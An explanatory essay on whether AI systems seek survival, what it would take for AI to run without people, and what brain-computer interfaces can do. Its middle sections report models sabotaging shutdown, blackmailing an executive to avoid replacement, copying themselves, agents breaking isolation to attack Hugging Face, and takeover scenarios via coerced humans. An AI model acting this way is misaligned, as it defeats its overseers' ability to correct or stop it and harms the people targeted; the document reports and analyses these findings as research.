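The standard reply to the argument from life is that survival can be a means to another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to acquire resources, because these would help it play more or better chess. Russell's argument about the off switch has the same form.

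An agent's exact goal may hardly affect whether it has reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off or stay on and choose any one of nine other outcomes. If its goal gives each of the ten outcomes a random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best for nine goals in ten. With *n* outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1). Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

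The agent in the calculation does not have to be alive or feel anything. It only has to rank outcomes, foresee that people may switch it off, and have some way to prevent that. However, the calculation assumes that the agent always makes the best choice for its goal and that the goal is picked at random. Training does not pick goals at random, and an agent whose goal includes obeying a shutdown order has no reason to resist one. Turner later warned against treating his theorems as predictions about trained systems.

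The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the reply for a different reason in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She points out that someone who agrees to fetch a cup of coffee does not start gathering the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. This is a fair objection to the idea that every intelligent agent pursues its goals without limit. But the person fetching coffee has many other goals, such as staying on good terms with whoever asked, and will still look before crossing the road. Mitchell's example shows that a goal need not lead to extreme behaviour if the agent also cares about other things, and engineers would have to make sure that an AI does.

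The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, says an agent that really cared would put its existence before its tasks. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works and loses skills it doesn't practise. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. This is a plausible picture of an artificial animal, but it doesn't show that an agent can't also have survival as a subgoal. Such an agent would defend itself only while that helped its task, and during that time it could be as hard to switch off as one that valued survival for its own sake.

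An agent that cares only about its task should accept being replaced by another system that will finish the task equally well, but an agent that cares about existing should still resist. Experiments on language models have come close to testing this.

### What models do when someone tries to switch them off

Hinton has said that chatbots already want to survive, and he told a London audience in 2025 about one that copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced. Quanta Magazine traced the story to tests by the organisation Apollo Research. The researchers had told the model that nothing mattered except promoting renewable energy. They had also given it a company email saying that the model was about to be replaced because the company no longer shared this aim. This undermines Hinton's claim that the model wanted to live, but it fits the reply that a system will try to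 survive as a means to a goal that people have given it. Mitchell herself warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, used a much less dramatic task. Models had to solve a series of easy mathematics problems on a computer they could control. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. In early tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

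Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models sabotaged shutdown because it was unclear which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not end it in every model. Its researchers suggested that training on mathematics and programming may reward models for getting round obstacles. They also found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which the goal of finishing the problems alone does not explain.

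*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, reports the blackmail experiments that Russell described. The researchers put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In 96 per cent of runs in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive who planned to replace it. Models did not blackmail anyone when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict between their goal and the company's. Many models still used blackmail when the researchers said that the replacement would share their goals, though usually less often.

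That last result is hard to explain as loyalty to a task. The models may have put some value on their own survival, but they may equally have been imitating stories about threatened machines. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55.1 per cent) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5 per cent). We might expect a model that was only acting out an obvious script to blackmail more often when it stated that it was in a test. But the difference does not settle the matter, because a model may also behave better when it identifies a situation as a test.

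Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute urge caution about all such studies in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare the studies with experiments in the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers thought they had taught apes to use language, partly because they relied on striking anecdotes and read human motives into the animals' behaviour. The comparison is a good reason to demand control conditions, such as those in the blackmail study, but a weaker reason to ignore sabotage that happens in most runs of a test, whatever the motive.

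By 2026 the institute was reporting that more capable systems sometimes went beyond their instructions. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and the results do not show that the model had goals of its own.

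### The Hugging Face attack

Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR studied what the agents had done and written. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

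METR's reading is uncertain, because an agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so people had told them to break into systems, though not into Hugging Face. They may also have been partly imitating human hackers, since the models had learned from accounts of them. But if METR is right, the agents' interest in the scoring program came from the test, not from any need to stay alive. They cooperated, went beyond where they were allowed to work and broke into a real company without the stake in their own survival that Jaeger and Di Paolo consider essential to a real agent.

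## 2023 to 2026: Could AI keep itself running without people?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed no need to stay alive, but they did need electricity, and people ran the power stations. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replied in 2023 that an AI that killed everybody would probably destroy itself too, because nobody would be left to operate the power stations or replace the many parts that can break. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.

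This argument is only about material viability, so it applies even to an AI that thinks brilliantly.

### From the mine to the running chip

A chip goes through several stages before it runs a model, and people work at all of them:

1. Mining. Crews dig up quartz for the silicon, along with copper and other metals. They operate the machines and repair them, often at remote sites.
2. Refining. Plants purify the silicon, melt it, grow it into a crystal and slice the crystal into thin discs called wafers. Machines do most of the handling, but technicians keep the furnaces working.
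3. Fabrication. In a factory called a fab, lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on the wafers, and other machines etch and coat them, over hundreds of steps. Engineers adjust the settings and fix faults.
4. Assembly. Factories cut up the wafers, package the chips and mount them in servers. Workers load the machines, connect cables and test the results.
5. Operation. Builders put up the data centre, technicians replace failed parts, and crews at power stations and on the lines keep the electricity on.

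Lorries, ships and ports connect these stages. Each stage also needs machines and chemicals that have their own supply chains, so it is hard to separate this chain from the rest of the economy.

Much of the know-how is tacit. Engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy, according to AI Impacts. An AI might work it out for itself, but it would have to test its skills before it could safely kill the people who already had them. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it hiding its goals. The AI could also persuade or force the experts to help, but they are spread across many countries.

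The point about detection is weaker than it looks, because an AI might not have to hide anything. If companies automate their own fabs and power stations to save money, they will run the tests openly and pay for them.

### Living off what people leave behind

An AI might also survive for years on existing equipment. Suppose everyone dies, but one AI as capable as John von Neumann is running on a chip wired to solar panels and controls two robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, so the AI doesn't need the grid. The robots collect more panels from rooftops and more chips from houses and data centres, and each chip runs another copy of the AI. When one robot breaks, the other repairs it.

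The power supply is feasible on a small scale. A data-centre GPU can draw 700 watts. A 400-watt rooftop panel in a sunny place averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night, so running one GPU constantly would take about nine panels and a set of batteries. Today's leading models each need several such GPUs at once, so the first copies would multiply slowly.

The chips might also last longer than AI Impacts assumed. Data centres run them hot all day, and owners often replace working chips because newer ones use less electricity for the same work. An AI that kept thousands of spares switched off in a cool, dry building could probably make its supply last for decades.

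Eventually an AI would have to make its own chips, but it could use a simpler method. Electron-beam machines draw circuits with a beam of electrons instead of printing them with light. They can make finer patterns than the best lithography machines and are much easier to build, but they are far too slow for a commercial fab. An AI with no customers could make up for that by building millions of them. It would still need very pure silicon and chemicals, and drawing the pattern is only one part of fabrication.

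These replies show that an AI could survive human extinction, but they assume that it already has competent robots and off-grid power on the day everyone dies. Without them, it would probably lose power within days or weeks. The AI could prepare in advance. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested imagining a human in a job that an AI might soon be given, such as finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people. A finance chief could order solar panels, batteries, spare chips and robots without attracting much attention.

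### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky used, now works at METR. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Such a population would have to repair and replace everything that keeps it running. To grow, it could at first make its software more efficient and run more copies on the same chips. After that, it would need more mines, chip factories and power stations. Over longer periods, it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with its own pollution and protect itself from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

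Vitalik Buterin had proposed a similar test as a definition of AGI. According to Coinlive, he would call an AI an AGI if it could carry on civilisation independently after all humans disappeared and it had been loaded into robot bodies. Buterin's test covers only the AI's abilities, whereas Cotra's also requires the equipment to be in place, so an AI could pass his and fail hers because people had never put it in charge of enough robots. Cotra's version is more useful for judging danger, since an AI that is able to run a power station will still lose power if it doesn't control one.

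She expects the equipment to follow quickly once AI can handle every part of its own production, because the companies involved will race to automate, and regulation and habit will delay them by a couple of years at most. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three thresholds that automation can cross in any industry. At adequacy, machines could keep producing without people, even if badly. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing all the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows the computer down.

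She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach supremacy a few years later. AI production, meaning the whole chain of mines, chip factories and power stations, would take longer because somebody has to build and install the robots. On this forecast, AI systems will for a time be better than people at designing AI but still need people to keep them running.

Hiroshi Yamakawa gave a far longer estimate in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024). He listed 21 technologies that AI would need, including self-repair, spare parts and a lasting energy supply, and concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century. But he asked language models to rate the technologies' difficulty, and they had no special knowledge of the subject, so the figure is little better than a guess.

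### Cotra's debate with Timothy B. Lee

In 2026, Asterisk magazine published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. They accept the same definition but give very different dates. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years. He puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

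Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with a full range of human abilities to the hundred million or more that would be needed. He relies mainly on experience with earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back. Driverless taxis are also taking years to spread, even though the software now works.

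This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of rapid progress in physical machines. However, AI chips are much more lucrative than lunch delivery, and robots in a fab don't have to avoid pedestrians.

**Robot hands.** Cotra thinks current humanoids are not very useful mainly because their "brains" are bad, and AI companies are improving those quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A robot can dance because dancing is fairly simple physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and a human hand is full of touch sensors. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

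**Repair.** A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A robot is not worth buying if its elbow motor wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks. But Lee's robot, with the motor that fails after a week, would earn only about $5,000 before it broke down.

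Lee expects companies to prefer specialised robots, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, which do 95 to 99 per cent of a job while a person does the rest. Production could then grow enormously and still stop if the people disappeared. Cotra answers that language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training, and she expects general-purpose robots to learn physical jobs in the same way. The disagreement matters because AI can't keep itself running without people unless machines also do the remaining 1 to 5 per cent.

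**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. He argues that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

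Lee doubts that automating fab workers would be hugely profitable, since machines probably do most of the routine work already and the remaining people fix the machines. Cotra replies that demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, and that automation would help companies open more fabs. Her answer is convincing for fabs, where an AI could spend years recording every fault and how the engineers fixed it. But as Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, suggested, it is less convincing for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain. Few companies have much reason to train an AI to do the jobs at these suppliers, but an AI that had to survive alone would need to do them.

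**Partly biological machines.** Cotra thinks AI could keep itself running without waiting for humanoid robots, because superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct laboratory work that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that people have built aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build an artificial bird that matches a real one's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

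Bacteria show that something very small can copy itself from common materials, but not how long it would take to design an artificial version. That depends mostly on how far intelligence can replace slow experiments, which Kelly and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

### How many robots, and for how long?

Cotra asked Lee whether a steady doubling of robot production would be a good basis for a forecast. Lee agreed that growth becomes fairly predictable once a good design exists, but said that repair would remain a problem.

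Suppose factories make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and double their output every year. After *n* years they have made

10,000 × (2^*n* − 1)

robots. That is about 82 million after 13 years, and the total passes 100 million a few months later. But the total includes robots that have worn out. If each robot lasts *L* years, where *L* is a whole number, the number still in service after 13 years is

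10,000 × (2^13 − 2^(13 − *L*)).

In the thirteenth year the factories make about 41 million robots. The last column of the table shows how many robots would eventually be in service if output stayed at that level.

| Working life | In service after 13 years | In service later, at constant output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 82 million | 410 million |
| 3 years | 72 million | 123 million |
| 1 year | 41 million | 41 million |
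| 1 week | 0.8 million | 0.8 million |

While output keeps doubling, most robots are new, so it makes little difference whether they last three years or ten. Once growth stops, the number in service is yearly output multiplied by working life. Robots that lasted a week could still reach 100 million in service after about 20 years of doubling, but only if factories were making more than 5 billion a year. Lee's concern about repair is therefore very serious if robots last a few weeks, but much less so if they last a few years.

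### Robots at the end of 2026

Actual production has recently more than doubled each year. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives about 13,000 humanoids for 2025. In August 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected more than 50,000 for the year, an increase of 210 per cent. That implies about 16,000 for 2025, so the research firms clearly count somewhat differently. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives the latest figures, more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

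If companies make 50,000 robots in 2026 and double their output every year, the total will pass 100 million around the end of 2036, near the end of Cotra's ten years. But extending a trend of a year or two through ten more doublings is risky, and most of these robots are not doing the kind of work that AI would need.

Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research and collecting training data. About 19 per cent served or guided visitors, 13 per cent (fewer than 3,000 robots) went into manufacturing and 5 per cent into warehouses and logistics. Vedomosti reports that factories and warehouses are still mainly running trials, although one company's robots have moved from a trial to everyday work in pharmacies. Nearly all production is in China, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More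 Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

The manufacturers say little about how long their robots last. AgiBot, the largest of them, had made 20,000 by September 2026. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, the company says its figures show it can mass-produce robots and deploy them effectively. It also calls prototyping, mass production and long-term maintenance entirely separate challenges. Figures for breakdowns and repair costs would be better evidence of self-sufficiency than the number of robots sold.

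In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks doubts that this generation of robots will become dexterous. He says the usual robot hand is still a pair of fingers that open and close, much as in the 1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one general kind, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

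He describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long. She still lit the match, which suggests that poor touch can slow a task without making it impossible. An AI with plenty of time might accept slow robots. But the woman had learned the skill with normal fingertips and could still feel with the rest of her hand.

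Brooks also argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Several train robots on videos of people's hands, which show movement but not force or touch. Machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit them. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. One reader answered that sceptics had said much the same about language models, which turned out well despite having no senses. The comparison is a fair warning against confident predictions, but language models had the internet to learn from, and no comparable store of data exists for handling objects.

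Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, and Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids, so neither man is neutral. Brooks adds that a full-sized humanoid can badly injure someone when it falls, and he advises people to stay three metres away. This danger will slow sales, but it would hardly matter in a world without people.

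### Language models in charge of robots

Robots' reasoning has improved faster than their manual skill, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google connected a language model to a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot could already perform several hundred simple skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. For each instruction, the language model scored how useful each skill would be as the next step, and another model scored how likely the robot was to succeed at it from where it stood. The robot multiplied the two scores, carried out the skill with the highest result and repeated the process. In a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence for 84 per cent of the instructions and completed 74 per cent.

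Newer systems often use a single vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Counterpoint Research reports that companies are now adding world models, so that a robot can predict the effects of its movements. It also reports that the Chinese company Galbot announced successful tests on a battery maker's production lines in March 2026. But according to Scientific American, most humanoids are still learning from human operators or in simulators.

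Fabs and laboratories are already heavily automated, but the automation is of a different kind. In a modern fab, overhead tracks carry wafers from one machine to the next, and people mostly step in when something fails. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and count the people each stage still needs. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), by Daniil Boiko and colleagues, describes a system based on GPT-4 that looked up chemical reactions, wrote instructions for laboratory machines and made the intended products. People still had to carry the sample plates between machines, a task that is easy for almost anyone.

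### People as the hands

That arrangement could spread well beyond chemistry. Cotra asked Lee about a society in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. But people might not find it very strange, since Russell's warehouse worker already takes instructions from software, and people will do most jobs if the pay is good enough.

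*The Industrial Explosion* treats AI-directed human labour as the first stage of a rapid industrial expansion, before fully autonomous robot factories. With an AI explaining each step, ordinary manual workers would perform nearly as well as the best ones, or even better. This stage needs only more capable AI, not better robots, so the paper expects it to come first and estimates that it could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. That estimate is theoretical, and spoken instructions can't give someone the manual skill that a surgeon or welder gains through practice.

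In at least one small trial, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and could email Andon Labs to ask for people to do physical work, such as refilling the shelves. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost. Managing people who have already agreed to help is much easier than recruiting strangers, but the trial shows that an AI needs little to get simple physical work done.

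Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would need. Cotra thinks that with millions of robots, a few thousand people might be enough to do the remaining jobs. Lee thinks the number would be far higher because those jobs are widely scattered. If a machine in a Chilean mine needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. Both think the number needed today is probably in the tens of millions.

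Whatever the number is, AI Impacts is right that killing everyone this early would defeat an AI's long-term goals. It allows that an AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survived, as some human murderers also kill themselves. But it adds that such an AI would have less reason to seek power by killing people.

But fifty million people are only about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. They would also need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the total would be higher, but nearly everyone else could still be left out.

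An AI's need for people does even less to prevent a takeover. Every dictator has depended on others to grow food, repair roads and carry weapons, and many have stayed in power for decades. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, but would need robots and industry of its own to rule a world without people. It might start by controlling one country through a human leader and then build the robots there. People could stop it most easily while it was building them, because factories are hard to hide.

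Human workers could refuse to cooperate, as they sometimes do with dictators. Tens of millions of them acting together would have a good deal of bargaining power. Cotra warns that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI would need only a small group of coerced or willing people. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might delay self-sufficient AI to keep its bargaining power, but he also thinks an AI that wanted to survive could treat the delay as a reason for conflict.

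## 2004 to 2026: What brain-computer interfaces can do and what merger would require

A delay would also give people time to merge with AI, if they had a way to do it. Brain-computer interfaces are the closest thing so far, but very few people have one implanted. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, quotes the engineer Will Biederman, who writes that implanted devices have reached "only around one hundred people". Biederman designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants and now runs a company that hopes to avoid surgery, so he has a reason to stress how small the number is. But it looks about right, since Neuralink and one Chinese device together account for more than 60 people.

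### How an implant reads the brain

A spinal injury can cut the muscles off from the brain without damaging the brain itself. Neurons in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, still fire when a paralysed person tries to move a hand. Turning that activity into the movement of a cursor takes four steps:

1. Electrodes pick up the activity. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it jumps for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode has to be within roughly a tenth of a millimetre to detect a single neuron clearly. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA* (2026).
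2. The implant detects spikes. It filters out slower electrical waves and noise, then registers a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold. The result is a list of counts, one for each electrode, which the implant updates many times a second.
3. A program called a decoder converts the counts into a movement. In the simplest version, the cursor's speed to the right is *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ, where each *c* is the count from one electrode and each *w* is a weight. Another set of weights gives the vertical speed. To find the weights, engineers ask the user to watch a moving cursor and try to follow it with the paralysed hand. As Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink implants brain-computer chip in first human trial participant* explains, the software has to learn each patient's own patterns.
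4. The user corrects the result. If the cursor drifts left, the user sees this and tries to move right. After a few minutes, users stop thinking about the hand and the cursor simply goes where they want, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which compiles the company's announcements.

For speech decoding, surgeons place electrodes over the brain areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. A decoder estimates the probability that the person is trying to make each of the roughly 40 sounds of English. A language model then searches for a sequence of words that fits both the sounds and normal usage. If the decoder can't tell "pill" from "bill", the model will choose "pill" after "I need to take my".

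This removes many errors, but some of what the user "says" then comes from a model of what people usually say. The system might replace a user's unusual thought with an ordinary one.

### Why writing to the brain is harder

The most successful devices that send information to the brain are cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received. They stimulate the auditory nerve with one or two dozen electrodes, and many users can follow speech on the telephone. But they rely on the brain's existing hearing system to interpret the signal.

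To write to the brain itself, software turns a signal from a sensor or computer into pulses of current. Electrodes deliver the pulses, and nearby neurons fire. The person describes the sensation, and engineers adjust the pulses. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues did this in *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (2021), with a paralysed man who was already steering a robotic arm with his thoughts. When the robot's fingers touched something, he felt it in his own hand. His median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

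Sight is harder. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported on a woman, blind for 16 years, who received 96 electrodes in her visual cortex. She saw spots of light and could recognise some letters. Neuralink plans a vision implant, Blindsight, but in January 2026 it was still waiting for regulators' permission. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports that Musk expects the implant's resolution to be low at first.

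Part of the difficulty is that current spreads from an electrode and sets off many neurons together, whereas a natural sensation depends on a much more precise pattern. Too much current can damage tissue or cause a seizure. Although engineers know which parts of the brain handle each fingertip, they don't know which pattern of firing represents a thought such as "the rent is due on Friday". Bostrom pointed out that this pattern probably differs from one brain to another.

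Mistakes are also harder to correct when a device writes to the brain than when it reads from it. A user can see that a decoder has moved the cursor the wrong way, but a writing error changes what the user perceives, and they may have nothing to check it against.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that physical skills would be especially hard to write into a brain. A pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting errors. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly, which matter more than piano playing for a merger with AI.

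### Bits per selection

To compare devices, researchers often ask users to choose among targets on a screen. The neurologist Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues took a formula from information theory for the number of bits, *B*, in each selection. With *N* targets and a probability *P* of hitting the right one,

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)].

The first term gives the information in a perfect selection, and the other two subtract something for errors. The formula assumes that all targets are equally likely and that a user who misses is equally likely to hit any of the others. For 30 targets and 95 per cent accuracy,

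*B* = 4.91 − 0.07 − 0.46 ≈ 4.4 bits.

A user who makes one selection a second therefore sends 4.4 bits a second, and one who needs two seconds for each sends 2.2.

The result depends heavily on the task. On a grid of 900 cells, one correct selection carries nearly 10 bits, so a user who makes one selection a second appears more than twice as fast as the user with 30 targets. That comparison is reasonable if the user needs such fine control, but someone who only wants to answer yes or no gets one bit from either screen.

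### From a cursor to sentences

The BrainGate trials, now run by a group of American universities and hospitals, began in 2004 with Matthew Nagle, who had been paralysed from the neck down in a stabbing. Surgeons put a 96-electrode array in his motor cortex. Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported in *Neuronal ensemble control of prosthetic devices by a human with tetraplegia* (2006) that he could open simulated email and work a television, even while talking, and could open and close an artificial hand. In 2012 the group reported that a woman paralysed by a stroke nearly 15 years earlier had used her implant to steer a robotic arm, lift a bottle of coffee and drink from it. Her array had been in place for more than five years, so implants can last, although their signals often weaken.

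Speed improved slowly at first. In a 2017 study at Stanford University, three people reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In 2021 a BrainGate participant produced 90 characters a minute by imagining writing by hand. A newer system decodes attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster of its two participants typed 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong.

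Decoding speech has been faster. In 2021 David Moses and colleagues decoded words from a man who had lost the ability to speak after a stroke, using electrodes on the surface of his brain. Two teams decoded speech much faster in 2023. Francis Willett and colleagues worked with a woman who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, and Sean Metzger and colleagues worked with a woman who had had a stroke. Metzger's team also gave her a talking face on a screen. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues put accuracy ahead of speed for a man with ALS, who used their system at home to talk to his family and friends.

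| Study | Possible words | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses and colleagues, 2021 | 50 | 15 | 26% |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |

Each study had one participant, and people normally talk at about 160 words a minute. Still, 32 reliable words a minute is a large improvement for somebody who cannot speak.

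The four participants in the studies above were all trying to speak, although the woman in Metzger's study did so silently. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues asked four people to imagine sentences without trying to say them. Using a 125,000-word vocabulary, their decoder got 26 per cent of words wrong for the best participant and 54 per cent for the worst. It could also detect numbers while people silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers in their heads.

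This is the closest anyone has come to mind reading as people usually imagine it, and it raised a privacy problem. To address it, the researchers trained one decoder to ignore inner speech and set another to start only when the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time.

### Neuralink's trials

Before his operation in January 2024, Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth, according to Vance's LIFE story. About a month after the operation, the implant began to fail. Investor.bg's *Neuralink получи зелена светлина да имплантира чипа си във втори пациент*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that only about 15 per cent of the threads had stayed in place. Arbaugh's brain had moved inside his skull up to three times as much as the company expected. Neuralink changed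 its software, which restored much of what he had lost, and proposed placing the threads eight millimetres deep in the next patient instead of three to five.

By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. According to Tesla Mag, the company says the signal improved in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh, and that the device has caused no serious harm. It says several participants have reached the 8 to 10 bits a second that people without disabilities average with a mouse, and one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Participants who linked letters to imagined finger movements typed up to 40 words a minute. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) adds that Nick has fed himself with a robotic arm. All these figures come from the company, which naturally publicises its best results.

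Arbaugh's record suggests that more electrodes do not bring a proportionally faster link. He reached 9.51 bits a second with only 15 per cent of his electrodes active, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX, and Nick has only narrowly beaten that. The comparison is rough because they are different people using different versions of the software, but the results seem to be levelling off at about the speed of a mouse. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the record "by orders of magnitude", according to Popular Science.

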